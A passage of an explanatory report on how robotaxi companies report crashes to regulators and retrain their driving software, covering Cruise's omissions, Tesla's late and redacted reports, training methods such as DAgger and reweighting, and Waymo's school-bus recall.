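Cruise's staff mainly explained that they had planned to play the full video, let it "speak for itself" and answer questions. This explanation is fairly convincing in NHTSA's case. One of the lawyers wrote after the call that the video had cut out before the car moved again and that the company would send the complete version, which it did within about three hours.

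A failed connection is a much less convincing explanation in the DMV's case. If the connection failed there too, Cruise should have sent the video that afternoon. It uploaded the video ten days later, after the DMV had asked for it and rejected a different video that lacked the clearest camera angles.

Poor communication explains some of the omissions. The chief legal officer said he went into the DMV meeting without knowing about the dragging, and different employees briefed different agencies. Senior managers were also preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed the robotaxi for the first impact. But confusion doesn't explain why two lawyers approved a report that left out the car's movement, which they knew about.

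The official conclusions about Cruise's intent differ. Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people, reviewed more than 205,000 documents and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. The firm considered it implausible that Cruise would hide from the DMV what it had sent to NHTSA. Yet in its agreement with prosecutors, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" NHTSA's investigation.

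Neither conclusion is decisive. The law firm worked for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) also notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but said nothing about GM's. The other conclusion is uncertain because a company may admit to a charge when a trial would cost more.

Cruise seems unlikely to have planned to conceal the dragging, since it gave NHTSA the evidence the same day and discussed it openly with city officials. But some employees seem to have realized that the DMV had missed it and kept quiet, which was withholding information whether or not anyone had planned it. Two people told the law firm that a colleague was relieved after the meeting, and one remembered the phrase "we dodged a bullet".

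### What would have helped at Cruise

Detection and recording worked well at Cruise, but reporting failed. Cruise was also slow to act on the fault internally, which has received less attention. According to Luu's notes, safety and engineering staff asked on the afternoon of October 3 whether to ground the fleet, and the chief executive and chief operating officer said no. Cruise's cars therefore stayed on California's streets for another three weeks with a fault that could make them drive on with a person underneath. In November, Cruise recalled 950 systems and developed an update that would have kept the car still.

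A larger fine would probably not have improved the one-day report. In the cost model of underreporting, a company gains from hiding an incident only when discovery is unlikely, but Cruise had sent NHTSA the video an hour before it filed the report. The maximum fine was already $26,315 a day, so a report left incomplete for a month could have cost about $800,000.

A better report form might well have helped. If it had asked whether the vehicle moved after first contact, how far, and whether anyone was underneath, the paralegal would have had to find out. NHTSA could also require the person who signs the report to have watched the full recording. The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency, not from Cruise. Agencies that receive a crash video could routinely share it, so that one bad internet connection would matter less.

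### Tesla's late driver-assistance reports

On August 19, 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting (AQ25002) after noticing that Tesla had reported crashes several months or more after they happened. Claims Journal describes them as crashes involving driver assistance, so they mostly involved cars with a human driver rather than robotaxis. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

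On October 10, NHTSA (2025) sent Tesla a list of more than 100 potentially delayed reports and asked when the company had first received notice of each crash. The reporting deadline runs from the date of that notice, so a report filed months after a crash can still be on time.

Tesla's explanation could therefore describe two different failures. Tesla may have had no notice of a crash if a faulty part in the car never transmitted the data. But if the data reached Tesla's servers and its software failed to find them, Tesla arguably had notice all along, because the order counts information in any form as notice. NHTSA asked about both possibilities, requesting a history of outages in the database and data-transmission systems since August 2021 and details of any communication modules in the cars that had not worked as designed.

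The agency asked whether Tesla had finished searching its backlog of data, and how it handled complaints or lawsuits that its own data did not confirm. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which *The Independent* had covered in September. According to the newspaper's headline, Tesla blamed a drunk driver. Even if the driver was drunk, that would not exempt the crash from the order if the system was on within 30 seconds of it.

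Tesla had to reply by November 21, 2025. The audit's current status is unclear. In a June 2026 letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two senators asked NHTSA a closely related question, whether it had examined crashes missing from Tesla's automatic data. They pointed out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it. If so, some of the worst crashes are among the most likely to be missing from the data.

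Tesla's process for learning from incidents failed at detection, or just after it, when nobody searched the data properly. The delay can do harm even if it was innocent. NHTSA began its investigation of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility after noticing a pattern in four reports, so late reports can delay an investigation.

A higher penalty for late filing would do little about crashes that a company does not know about. A duty to keep the detection system working would be more useful, and a company could easily test the system. Suppose its software normally finds 20 reportable crashes a month and then finds five. If crashes occur independently, chance alone would produce a count that low less than once in 10,000 months, so an engineer should check the software before the company concludes that crashes have fallen. Regulators could also compare the company's reports with police records and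 lawsuits, which do not depend on a working modem.

### The redacted robotaxi narratives

Tesla gave NHTSA the narratives of its robotaxi crashes but claimed confidentiality for every one, so the public saw only the coded fields. Waymo, Zoox and the other robotaxi companies published detailed accounts, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. All 17 of Tesla's narratives became public in May 2026, after the company filed new versions without the confidentiality claim.

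The 17 crashes happened in Austin between July 2025 and March 2026, each with a safety monitor in the car. In six, another road user hit a stationary Tesla. In five, the ADS drove into a fixed object or parked vehicle, such as a metal chain, a pole or a tow truck. The text considerably changes the meaning of several reports.

| Crash | Coded fields | What the narrative adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | Fixed object, 8 mph | A remote driver took over and drove up a kerb into a metal fence |
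| December 2025 | Fixed object, 17 mph | Uneven pavement punctured a tyre, which touched a kerb as the car slowed to pull over |
| January 2026 | Bus, 0 mph | A turning bus scraped the stopped car |
| January 2026 | Fixed object, 9 mph | A remote driver took over and drove into a construction barricade |

Gioino (2026) wrote *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* without access to the crash narratives. The article reported fourteen crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, compared with Tesla's own figure for human drivers of one minor collision every 229,000 miles. It called the 17 mph crash "perhaps most damning", but the narrative makes that crash look like one of the less worrying ones.

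The ADS drove into a fixed object or parked vehicle in five of those 14 crashes, or one every 160,000 miles. Comparing that figure with the human one would also be unfair, because the human figure includes crashes in which the driver was rear-ended. The narratives are more useful for understanding what went wrong than for correcting the comparison.

The two crashes under remote driving are the most useful finding. In both, the car was stationary, the safety monitor asked for help, and a remote driver then drove the car into an obstacle. One caused a minor injury. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that remote staff at other robotaxi companies typically advise the software instead of driving the car. An engineer who read only "fixed object" would look for a fault in perception or planning, when the problem may have been the remote driver's view,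 a delay in the connection or poor training.

The two crashes happened six months apart and are similar enough to raise the question of whether Tesla changed anything after the first. The narratives do not include enough information to answer it, and outsiders could not have asked it until May 2026.

### Are crash narratives trade secrets?

Tesla argued that competitors could use the reports to judge the progress of its automated driving, and that publication would cause it financial harm. The argument has some merit, because a detailed narrative can reveal which situations a company's software can't handle, how often it needs human help and perhaps how its sensors work. A company that has paid to discover a rare fault might not want to share what it learned with rivals for free.

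But this last point is also a reason to publish, since a rival's remote drivers may have the same poor view. Financial harm from customers learning about crashes is not a good reason for secrecy either, since public reporting is partly meant to inform them. Tesla's narratives, as Electrek paraphrases them, are a few sentences long and contain almost nothing about how the software works. Tesla's competitors had been publishing similar accounts without obvious damage.

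Blacking out every narrative hurt Tesla in one way, because readers could not see how many crashes other people had caused. A sensible rule would let a company remove a sensor specification or a line about an unreleased feature if it gave a reason for each deletion, but not the account of what the vehicle did. NHTSA's chief counsel can already reject unjustified confidentiality claims. According to the senators' letter, in June 2026 Tesla was still regularly redacting details of crashes involving Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance system, even though the robotaxi narratives had been made public.

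The redactions kept outsiders from learning from the reports, though Tesla and NHTSA still could. A higher penalty for failing to report would not have helped, because Tesla had filed the reports and the order allowed it to request confidentiality. Independent witnesses could have described a car hitting a fence, but they could hardly have known that someone elsewhere was steering it. The simplest remedy is a coded field that companies cannot redact, showing whether the ADS, a person inside or a remote driver was controlling the vehicle in the final seconds.

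## Retraining: how a recorded incident changes the driving system

Even a complete record of an incident makes later trips safer only if engineers use it to change how the cars drive. Much of a modern robotaxi's behaviour comes from *models*, programs that learned to drive from recorded examples. Engineers usually change a model by *retraining* it on new examples.

Zoox took nine days to go from a crash to a fleet-wide update in April 2025, according to its timeline in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025). On April 8, one of its empty robotaxis collided with a car in Las Vegas. When a car edged out of a driveway and then stopped, the software could predict with too much confidence that it would keep pulling out. Zoox paused all driverless operations. By April 10, simulations had shown that the fault appeared only above 40 mph, so service resumed on slower roads. Engineers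 confirmed the cause on April 11 and started testing an update the same day. The update passed a safety review on April 15, and every Zoox robotaxi on public roads had it by April 17.

Zoox described the fault precisely but called the remedy only "a software update". An engineer at another company can't tell whether Zoox retrained its prediction model or wrote a rule about driveways. Zoox had new code three days after the crash, which suggests a narrow change, but that is a guess.

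### From a trigger to a training clip

*Developing IncidentUIdroid* (Mehta, Chkhaidze and Wang, 2020) describes how a takeover triggered incident recording in Nvidia's test cars. After a takeover, a screen displayed a survey about the cause, and the car blocked autonomous mode until someone submitted it. A second person in the car could also press a button to log a manoeuvre that was uncomfortable but needed no takeover. The possible causes included "End of Drive" and "Safety Issue", so Nvidia could immediately separate planned stops from dangerous moments. Blocking autonomous mode guarantees an answer, although a bored tester may pick the quickest one. Mehta and colleagues were students building the survey app, and they did not describe in detail how Nvidia's engineers used the answers to improve the software.

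Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company searches its driverless cars' logs with a model it calls the Critic. When the Critic flags poor driving, Waymo generates better alternatives to use as training data, then tests the retrained system in simulation and puts it through a safety review. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that riders and communities also supply feedback, and that software labels the extracted data. Neither account gives the number of events the Critic flags, the share it misses or the share that leads to a change.

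The Critic may miss the same problems as the driving software, because Waymo built both of them, and the simulator, on the same underlying model. Waymo warns that without a discerning Critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework". Complaints from police and riders can reveal events that both systems miss.

The car then has to save and upload enough data. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai that save the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after each takeover. Each recording includes the sensor data, the model's plans and what the human did. The team discarded recordings with missing sensor data or broken trajectories, which left 11,162. Discarding them is sensible for training, but a failing sensor can cause both a dangerous moment and a gap in the data, so someone should review the discarded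 recordings.

During *triage*, analysts decide which events to prioritize. Zoox's job advert *Systems Triage Engineer* lists the criteria as severity, urgency, and potential impact on safety and performance. It doesn't give the ranking scale, so an outsider can't tell where a late response to a cyclist would fall.

Triage also involves removing duplicates from the training data. On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. If several of them did so at the same site, their recordings would show nearly the same cones from nearly the same angle, and training on all of them would mostly teach the model about that one site. The engineers need only one or two of those clips for training, but linking the duplicates is safer than deleting them because it preserves the count, and seven entries in a day are more alarming than one.

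### What if nobody had intervened?

When a person takes over, the recording doesn't show what the car would have done next. Playing it back doesn't help much, because nothing in it responds to the software, a limitation Waymo compares to stepping into a video replay. Applied Intuition's *Using Re-Simulation to Verify an AV Stack Against Disengagements* points out that engineers can't tell from plain replay whether a takeover was necessary. To find out, they rebuild the scene in a simulator, leave out the takeover and let the software keep driving. They can then change the weather or add a pedestrian and run the scene again.

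Engineers can rebuild the scene from the recorded sensor data, but NVIDIA notes that such reconstructions depend on what the car originally captured. If the simulated car swerves into a side street that the real car's cameras barely saw, the simulator has little data to render it. A model that generates new sensor data avoids this limit. Waymo (2026) describes a simulation that follows a real event and then switches to generated camera and lidar images. However, the generated street may be wrong, and an error could make a dangerous plan look safe.

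Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, described the company's approach in an October 2025 talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*. According to a summary reposted from Merritt, Tesla generates synthetic video for eight cameras at once, adds hazards such as a car cutting in, and replays past failures to see whether a new model handles them. Tesla does not publish how many of the replayed failures recur, which an outsider would need to know to judge the approach.

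The hardest part to simulate is how other people would have reacted. Suppose a safety driver brakes for a merging lorry, and the lorry pulls in. If the simulated car doesn't brake and the lorry repeats its recorded path, they collide. A real lorry driver might have seen the gap closing and waited. But if the simulated lorry always waits, no takeover will ever look necessary. Engineers should simulate a range of plausible lorry drivers and record the share of runs that end in a crash, such as 30 in 100, because a single verdict would hide the uncertainty.

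### Choosing a remedy

This table's speeds for rules, training data and rewards are rough estimates because companies rarely disclose which of the three a software update changed.

| Remedy | Speed | How far it reaches | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restricting where or when cars drive | Same day | Covers faults that nobody understands yet, but only in the restricted conditions | Costs service and leaves the fault in place |
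| Changing the map | Hours for one place, weeks for a whole service area | Mapped places and permanent objects | No help with anything new or temporary |
| Writing a rule | Days to weeks | Every place where the software recognises the situation | Fails when recognition fails, and can conflict with other rules |
| Adding training data | Weeks | Possibly similar situations that nobody listed | Can change unrelated behaviour |
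| Changing the reward | Weeks or longer | Potentially all driving | Hardest to predict |

Companies often combine remedies. After an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater on April 20, 2026, Waymo restricted driving in risky places and weather the same day while it worked on a permanent fix, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

An earlier crash shows why one remedy may not be enough. In May 2024, a Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists the conditions that had to coincide. The map had no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface, the perception software had given the pole a low "damage score", the pole was in the car's intended path, and the car had nothing else nearby to avoid. Waymo added road edges to the map and improved the software's response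 to poles. The added edges protect cars from poles that mappers have dealt with, and the software should also protect them from poles the mappers missed. All affected cars had the new software within 13 days and the new map within 16. The map probably took longer because Waymo checked it for similar poles elsewhere.

A rule such as "never enter a lane behind cones" would suit Waymo's onboard validation layer, which checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic law. But the rule does nothing if the car doesn't detect the cones, and it is wrong when a police officer waves the car through.

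The speed of a fix may depend more on the number of causes than on the type of remedy. After a Waymo car hit a pickup that was being towed backwards on December 11, 2023, the company had a new release ready within nine days, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*. Zoox took 25 days to update its software after a car drove into heavy smoke at a fire in June 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). But it took 115 days to deal with cars that crossed lane lines near intersections. Zoox found 62 such crossings with several causes, including mislabelled double-parked vehicles and unexpected route changes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) states that a first update, after 73 days, dealt with only "a portion" of them.

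### How a model learns from corrections

The simplest way to train a driving model is *imitation learning*, in which the model learns to copy recorded human driving. But good drivers rarely get into trouble, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from it. A small error can put the car in a position that doesn't appear in the recordings, where the model is likely to make another error.

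Suppose a model makes ten decisions a second and gets one in a thousand wrong. Over a minute, or 600 decisions, it will make 0.6 errors on average if it recovers at once. If it never recovers after its first error, it will be off course for an average of about 149 of the 600 decisions.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell addressed this in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) with an algorithm called *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation:

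1. Let the current model drive, and record the situations it gets into.
2. Ask an expert what to do in each of those situations.
3. Add the answers to all the earlier data.
4. Train a new model on the whole collection, and repeat.

In DAgger, the expert labels every situation the model reaches, so the model learns how to recover from its own mistakes. Takeovers supply similar data, but a safety driver demonstrates the right action only after taking over. If the driver takes over a second late, the recording contains a second of bad driving followed by a correction, and a model that copies it will learn to correct late. If the takeover was unnecessary, the model will learn to drive too cautiously.

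*Preference learning* uses a comparison instead of a single right answer. Engineers treat the expert's action as better than the model's and train the model to shift probability from one to the other. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TakeAD*, used a loss that, leaving aside an adjustment for length, is

loss = −log σ(β × (log p(expert's action) − log p(model's action)) − γ)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, β sets how strongly the difference counts, and γ sets the margin. Training lowers the loss by making the expert's action more likely than the model's.

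Liu and colleagues collected takeovers in a simulator. A rule-based expert ran alongside the model and took control for two seconds whenever it predicted a collision or its steering differed sharply from the model's. The team first trained the model to imitate the expert, as in DAgger, then applied preference learning, and repeated both steps. On Bench2Drive, a simulated driving test, the model's driving score was 12.5% higher than that of the best earlier method. The gain can't all be attributed to the takeover data, because the team also added a part to the model that controls the steering, throttle and brakes directly. The expert was also unrealistically good, because it read the exact position of every road user from the simulator, including those a human safety driver couldn't see, such as a cyclist behind a van.

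In *reinforcement learning*, the model learns without a demonstration by driving in a simulator. It receives rewards for progress and penalties for errors such as collisions, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high total. It can practise many versions of an incident, which is useful when a company has only one recording of a rare event. OpenDriveLab, which developed a system called World Engine, proposes reconstructing failures at intersections and running them "ten thousand times with controlled variation". But the model will exploit any flaw in the simulator or the reward.

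### An experiment with late and needless takeovers

Ren and colleagues tried to correct for bad takeovers before training on them. For each moment before a takeover, they built 134 possible paths: the recorded path, 32 plans from the deployed model, three random variations of each plan, and five versions of the human's correction that started between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds earlier.

The team then trained a second model to score the paths. It learned to give higher scores to paths close to what human drivers did, and lower scores to recorded driving that led to a takeover within six seconds. When another path scored clearly higher than the recorded one, the team used that path as the training example instead. They did this for about a third of the examples in those six-second windows. The driving model could therefore learn to brake earlier than the human had.

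The team kept 587 takeover scenes out of training, rebuilt them in a simulator, and tested each version on them. The table shows how many scenes each version completed without a collision or other failure, calculated from the published percentages. "Path optimization" corrected the recorded paths using preset penalties, and "reward tuning" trained the driving model directly on the second model's scores.

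| Type of scene | Deployed model | Direct imitation | Path optimization | Reward tuning | Ren and colleagues' method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another vehicle cuts in (245) | 213 | 208 | 200 | 216 | 227 |
| Meeting oncoming traffic (57) | 35 | 45 | 48 | 42 | 47 |
| Passing an obstacle with traffic oncoming (49) | 20 | 19 | 20 | 18 | 25 |
| Junction (189) | 128 | 140 | 134 | 145 | 146 |
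| Unprotected left turn (47) | 20 | 30 | 20 | 33 | 34 |
| All (587) | 416 (71%) | 442 (75%) | 422 (72%) | 454 (77%) | 479 (82%) |

Copying the takeovers directly fixed 26 scenes overall, so even imperfect corrections are useful. It did worse than the deployed model in two categories, but only by five scenes out of 245 and one out of 49. Differences that small could easily be chance, so they are weak evidence that copying teaches bad habits. The new method's 37-scene lead over direct copying is better evidence that correcting the takeovers helped.

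All 587 scenes came from takeovers, so the results don't show whether the retrained model became worse at ordinary driving. The surrounding traffic also followed its recorded paths whatever the car did, which is the same problem as with the merging lorry. The team did not test the retrained model on the road.

### How much weight should an incident get?

Suppose a company has 200 clips of cyclists emerging from behind parked vans, and 10 million ordinary clips. If training picks clips at random, only one example in 50,000 will show the incident, and the model may hardly change. *Reweighting* makes training pick the incident clips more often. If each one counts *w* times as much as an ordinary clip,

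incident share = 200w ÷ (200w + 10,000,000)

The last column of the table assumes that 100,000 of the ordinary clips show a parked van with no cyclist behind it.

| Weight | Incident share of training | Uses of each incident clip in 10 million examples | Share of parked vans with a hidden cyclist, as the model sees it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.002% | 1 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 100 | 17% |
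| 1,000 | 2% | 980 | 67% |
| 10,000 | 17% | 8,333 | 95% |

Even a 2% share teaches the model that two out of three parked vans hide a cyclist. It may then brake hard for vans with nobody behind them. If a car passes five parked vans per mile and brakes hard needlessly for one in a thousand, it will do so once every 200 miles. Over the 33.3 million miles that Waymo drove in California in one quarter, that would be about 166,000 stops.

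Needless braking can hurt people. In April 2024, motorcycles rear-ended two Zoox test cars within four days. Both cars had braked unnecessarily hard, one of them in reaction to a cyclist alongside, according to Zoox's chronology for NHTSA. Zoox didn't attribute the braking to reweighting, but giving recorded incidents too much weight in training could produce the same behaviour.

At very high weights, the model may also memorize the clips. For example, after seeing the same white van 8,333 times, it may learn to brake for white vans.

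One way to limit both problems is to give the lookalikes more weight too. If every clip with a parked van, with or without a cyclist, counts ten times, these clips make up about 9% of training, and the share of them with a hidden cyclist stays at 0.2%. The car should still be cautious at those odds, because hitting a cyclist is far worse than slowing down unnecessarily. But engineers should build that caution into the reward or the braking rule, where they can see and adjust it, instead of training the model on false odds.

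Ren and colleagues' results also support limiting the replacement of recorded paths. When they removed their limits, the share of paths replaced rose from 34% to 78%, but the model completed 12 fewer of 591 scenes.

### Learning the case but not the class

Waymo's fixes for its trouble with freeway closures in 2026 each seem to have been too narrow. In April, six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On May 18, its cars entered construction zones in the Bay Area seven times by driving between cones. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The June update addressed both faults and made cars slow down when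 they might be in such a zone.

Rivers reported eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. Waymo blamed "unusual circumstances" and was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

Each change may have worked for the kind of closure that prompted it. A car that has learned to obey ramp signs can still drive through a gap between cones. The June update may also have prevented most entries, leaving these 11. Nobody outside Waymo can tell without knowing how many closures its cars passed correctly.

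To train the system on a class of incidents, engineers first have to identify what those incidents share. Here, the shared feature is that a road crew had closed the lane, not that there were cones. Engineers can then vary everything else in simulation, such as the spacing, lighting, signs and presence of workers, and keep some kinds of closure out of training to use as tests. If a model trained on cones and barrels drives through a line of flares, it has learned to recognise those objects rather than lane closures.

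### Training against the reported measure

A company could be tempted to train its cars to improve the figures it has to report. Suppose it adds a penalty for braking harder than 5 m/s², California's reporting threshold. A car could avoid the penalty by noticing hazards sooner, which would make it safer, or by never braking harder than 4.9 m/s², even when harder braking would prevent a crash.

At 14 m/s (31 mph), a car 19 metres from a stationary vehicle has to brake at about 5.2 m/s² to stop in time. If it braked at 4.9 m/s², it would hit the vehicle at about 3 m/s (7 mph). The company's braking record would look better because a reportable braking event would have become a crash.

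There is no public evidence that a robotaxi company has done this. But if a software update moved many events from just above 5 m/s² to just below it, without the cars starting to brake any earlier, a regulator with access to the full logs should be suspicious.

Training on an imperfect measure can go wrong without any bad intent. Ren and colleagues found that reward tuning did worse than their own method, although both used the same kind of scores. They suggest the retrained model drifted from the driving that the scoring model had learned to judge, which made the scores less reliable.

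In one simulated scene from the same study, the deployed model braked at about 2.5 m/s² and hit a pedestrian. The retrained model braked earlier and harder, at up to 3.8 m/s², and stopped. Neither model reached California's threshold.

### Keeping some incidents out of training

A model that handles an incident it trained on may only have memorized that incident. Companies therefore need *held-out* incidents, which they use for testing and never for training. They should split the data by event and place, not by clip. If two cars enter the same road closure and one recording is used for training and the other for testing, the test will be too easy.

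When there are few incidents, holding some out for testing noticeably shrinks the training set. Keeping back 40 of the 200 cyclist clips removes a fifth of the training examples, and the test is still imprecise. Even if the new model passes all 40, its true failure rate on such events could be as high as 7%, at the 95% confidence level.

A test set also becomes less reliable as engineers reuse it to choose between models. Suppose they try 20 versions of a model, each with a true pass rate of 90% on such tests. If the versions' errors are independent, there is about an 80% chance that at least one will pass 39 or more of the 40. The engineers will probably choose that version and believe that it fails at most one time in 40, when it actually fails one time in ten. Ren and colleagues compared different settings of their method on the same simulated benchmark that produced their main result.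 If they also used that benchmark to choose the settings, the 82% success rate is probably a little too high.

Splitting incidents by date lets a company keep fewer of them permanently out of training. It could train on everything up to September, test on October's incidents, and then add those to the next round of training. Each release would be tested on events that its engineers couldn't have tuned it for. Some months may produce too few incidents for a useful test, so a small permanent test set is still worth keeping.

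### Regression tests and staged release

A *regression* is something that an update makes worse. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, path optimization completed 13 more scenes with oncoming traffic than the deployed model, but 13 fewer in which another vehicle cut in. Its overall score still rose slightly, so a company that looked only at that score might release a model that put its passengers in more danger when other vehicles cut in.

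Companies look for regressions by rerunning old tests on each new version. In a Zoox job advert, The Muse's *Software Quality Assurance Engineer*, the duties include making sure that existing functions do not regress "from release to release". The tests should have a separate pass mark for each type of situation, so that gains in one can't offset losses in another. They should also include plenty of ordinary driving, because tests drawn only from past incidents would not catch a car that now brakes for every parked van. Waymo has published the criteria it uses to approve releases, which it presents as a way to hold itself accountable (Waymo, 2025). Outsiders can check whether the criteria are sensible, but they need to see the results to check whether a particular release met them.

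Simulation can miss regressions, so a cautious company releases an update to part of its fleet first. Zoox sent its fix for unnecessary hard braking to test cars with safety drivers on July 30, 2024, and to its driverless cars 100 days later, on November 7. A staged release limits the harm from a faulty update, but it can also leave the old fault on the road longer. Zoox kept interim measures in place for the driverless cars until they got the update, and said that neither fault had occurred in those cars.

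Waymo moved faster with its June 2026 update for construction zones. It began installing the software on June 16, resumed some freeway driving on June 25 and finished the installation by June 29. A staged release also lets a company compare old and new software on the same streets in the same weeks, if it waits long enough for the cars to encounter the situation the update was meant to fix.

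## Checking that a fix worked: Waymo's school-bus and flood recalls

By November 17, 2025, Waymo had updated the software in all 3,067 robotaxis that might illegally pass a stopped school bus, but some of its cars continued to do so. A company can install a fix within days without knowing whether it works, and public recall paperwork mostly tracks installation. That makes sense for privately owned cars, because the hard part is getting owners to bring them in. Waymo owns its cars and can update them all within two weeks, so checking that they then behave correctly is harder than installing the fix.

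### How the violations came to light

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, a small stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off. *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (Wessling, 2025) reports that a local television station, WXIA-TV, aired a video of a violation that month.

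NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on October 17. The opening document, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one media report and no crashes. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar earlier incidents were likely.

FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars* reports that the Atlanta case prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review footage from its bus cameras. By October the cameras had recorded 12 violations by Waymo vehicles. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that on October 29 a district lawyer asked Waymo to act immediately and pay $2,100 in outstanding fines. By November 20 the count had reached 19.

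Waymo had noticed the problem too. Its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), dates the first known event to September 22, when the company's field monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. In October, Waymo's engineers traced an increase in such passes to a software release of August 20, which had reached most of the fleet by mid-September. Waymo's cars are designed to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, and it could now determine that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way and should move.

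None of this could have reached NHTSA through the standing order, because the cars hit nothing. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required crash report five days later. To learn of the school-bus violations, NHTSA depended on a television station and a school district that happened to have cameras on its buses. A city without such cameras could have had just as many violations without anyone outside Waymo knowing. In December 2025, investigators asked Waymo how it had first learned of each incident and requested video of incidents that the standing order did not cover (NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025)).

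### Installed, then declared fixed

Waymo decided on October 30 to release a correction ahead of its normal schedule, and installed it between November 5 and 17. On the first day, it told the school district in a letter that software updates were in place to resolve the issue. The district recorded five more violations after the letter. In one, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

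Austin ISD's lawyers told Waymo in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) that its updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". They demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that the cars would obey the law, but Waymo declined.

Those five violations were weaker evidence against the update than the district thought. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that all 19 violations happened by November 14, three days before Waymo finished installing the update. Some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software. Finding out would require matching each violation to the car's software version, and NHTSA asked Waymo for that information in December. Waymo's letter was also premature, because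 the rollout had only just begun. On November 24, a week after the rollout ended, the head of NHTSA's defects office still had to ask Waymo whether a fix existed (Topka 2025, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

A violation on December 1 was harder to explain, because every affected car had the update by then. The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said it showed that the changes "did not resolve the issue", according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. The next day, Waymo's safety board decided on a recall. When the company announced the recall on December 5, it said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). It also said its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses.

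Waymo's December 10 filing does not contain enough information to check either statement. Waymo reported "successful validation" of the update but did not describe the tests. It also said its board had considered how often human drivers pass school buses, but gave neither their rate nor its own. It listed 12 citations related to the fault, the last on November 14. The list does not include the December 1 violation, perhaps because it had a different cause, but a reader of the filing would think the problem had ended in mid-November.

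A violation on January 12, 2026, involved a remote assistant's wrong answer. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

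The update may have fixed the August fault, since the car did stop and wait. But the children boarding the bus were in the same danger as before, so a company has to count every illegal pass, whatever the cause, to know whether children are safer.

Education Week (2026) reported that the district had recorded 23 violations by the time the safety board opened its investigation on January 23. Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". This is a little unfair, because it compares single drivers with a whole fleet. Still, Waymo is the one organization that can correct every car, so it ought to learn more from a ticket than a person does.

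### What the recall query does and doesn't establish

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its evaluation and opened a *recall query*, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after November 17, 2025, the date on which Waymo said every affected car had the fix (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). The public version of NHTSA's document withholds the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

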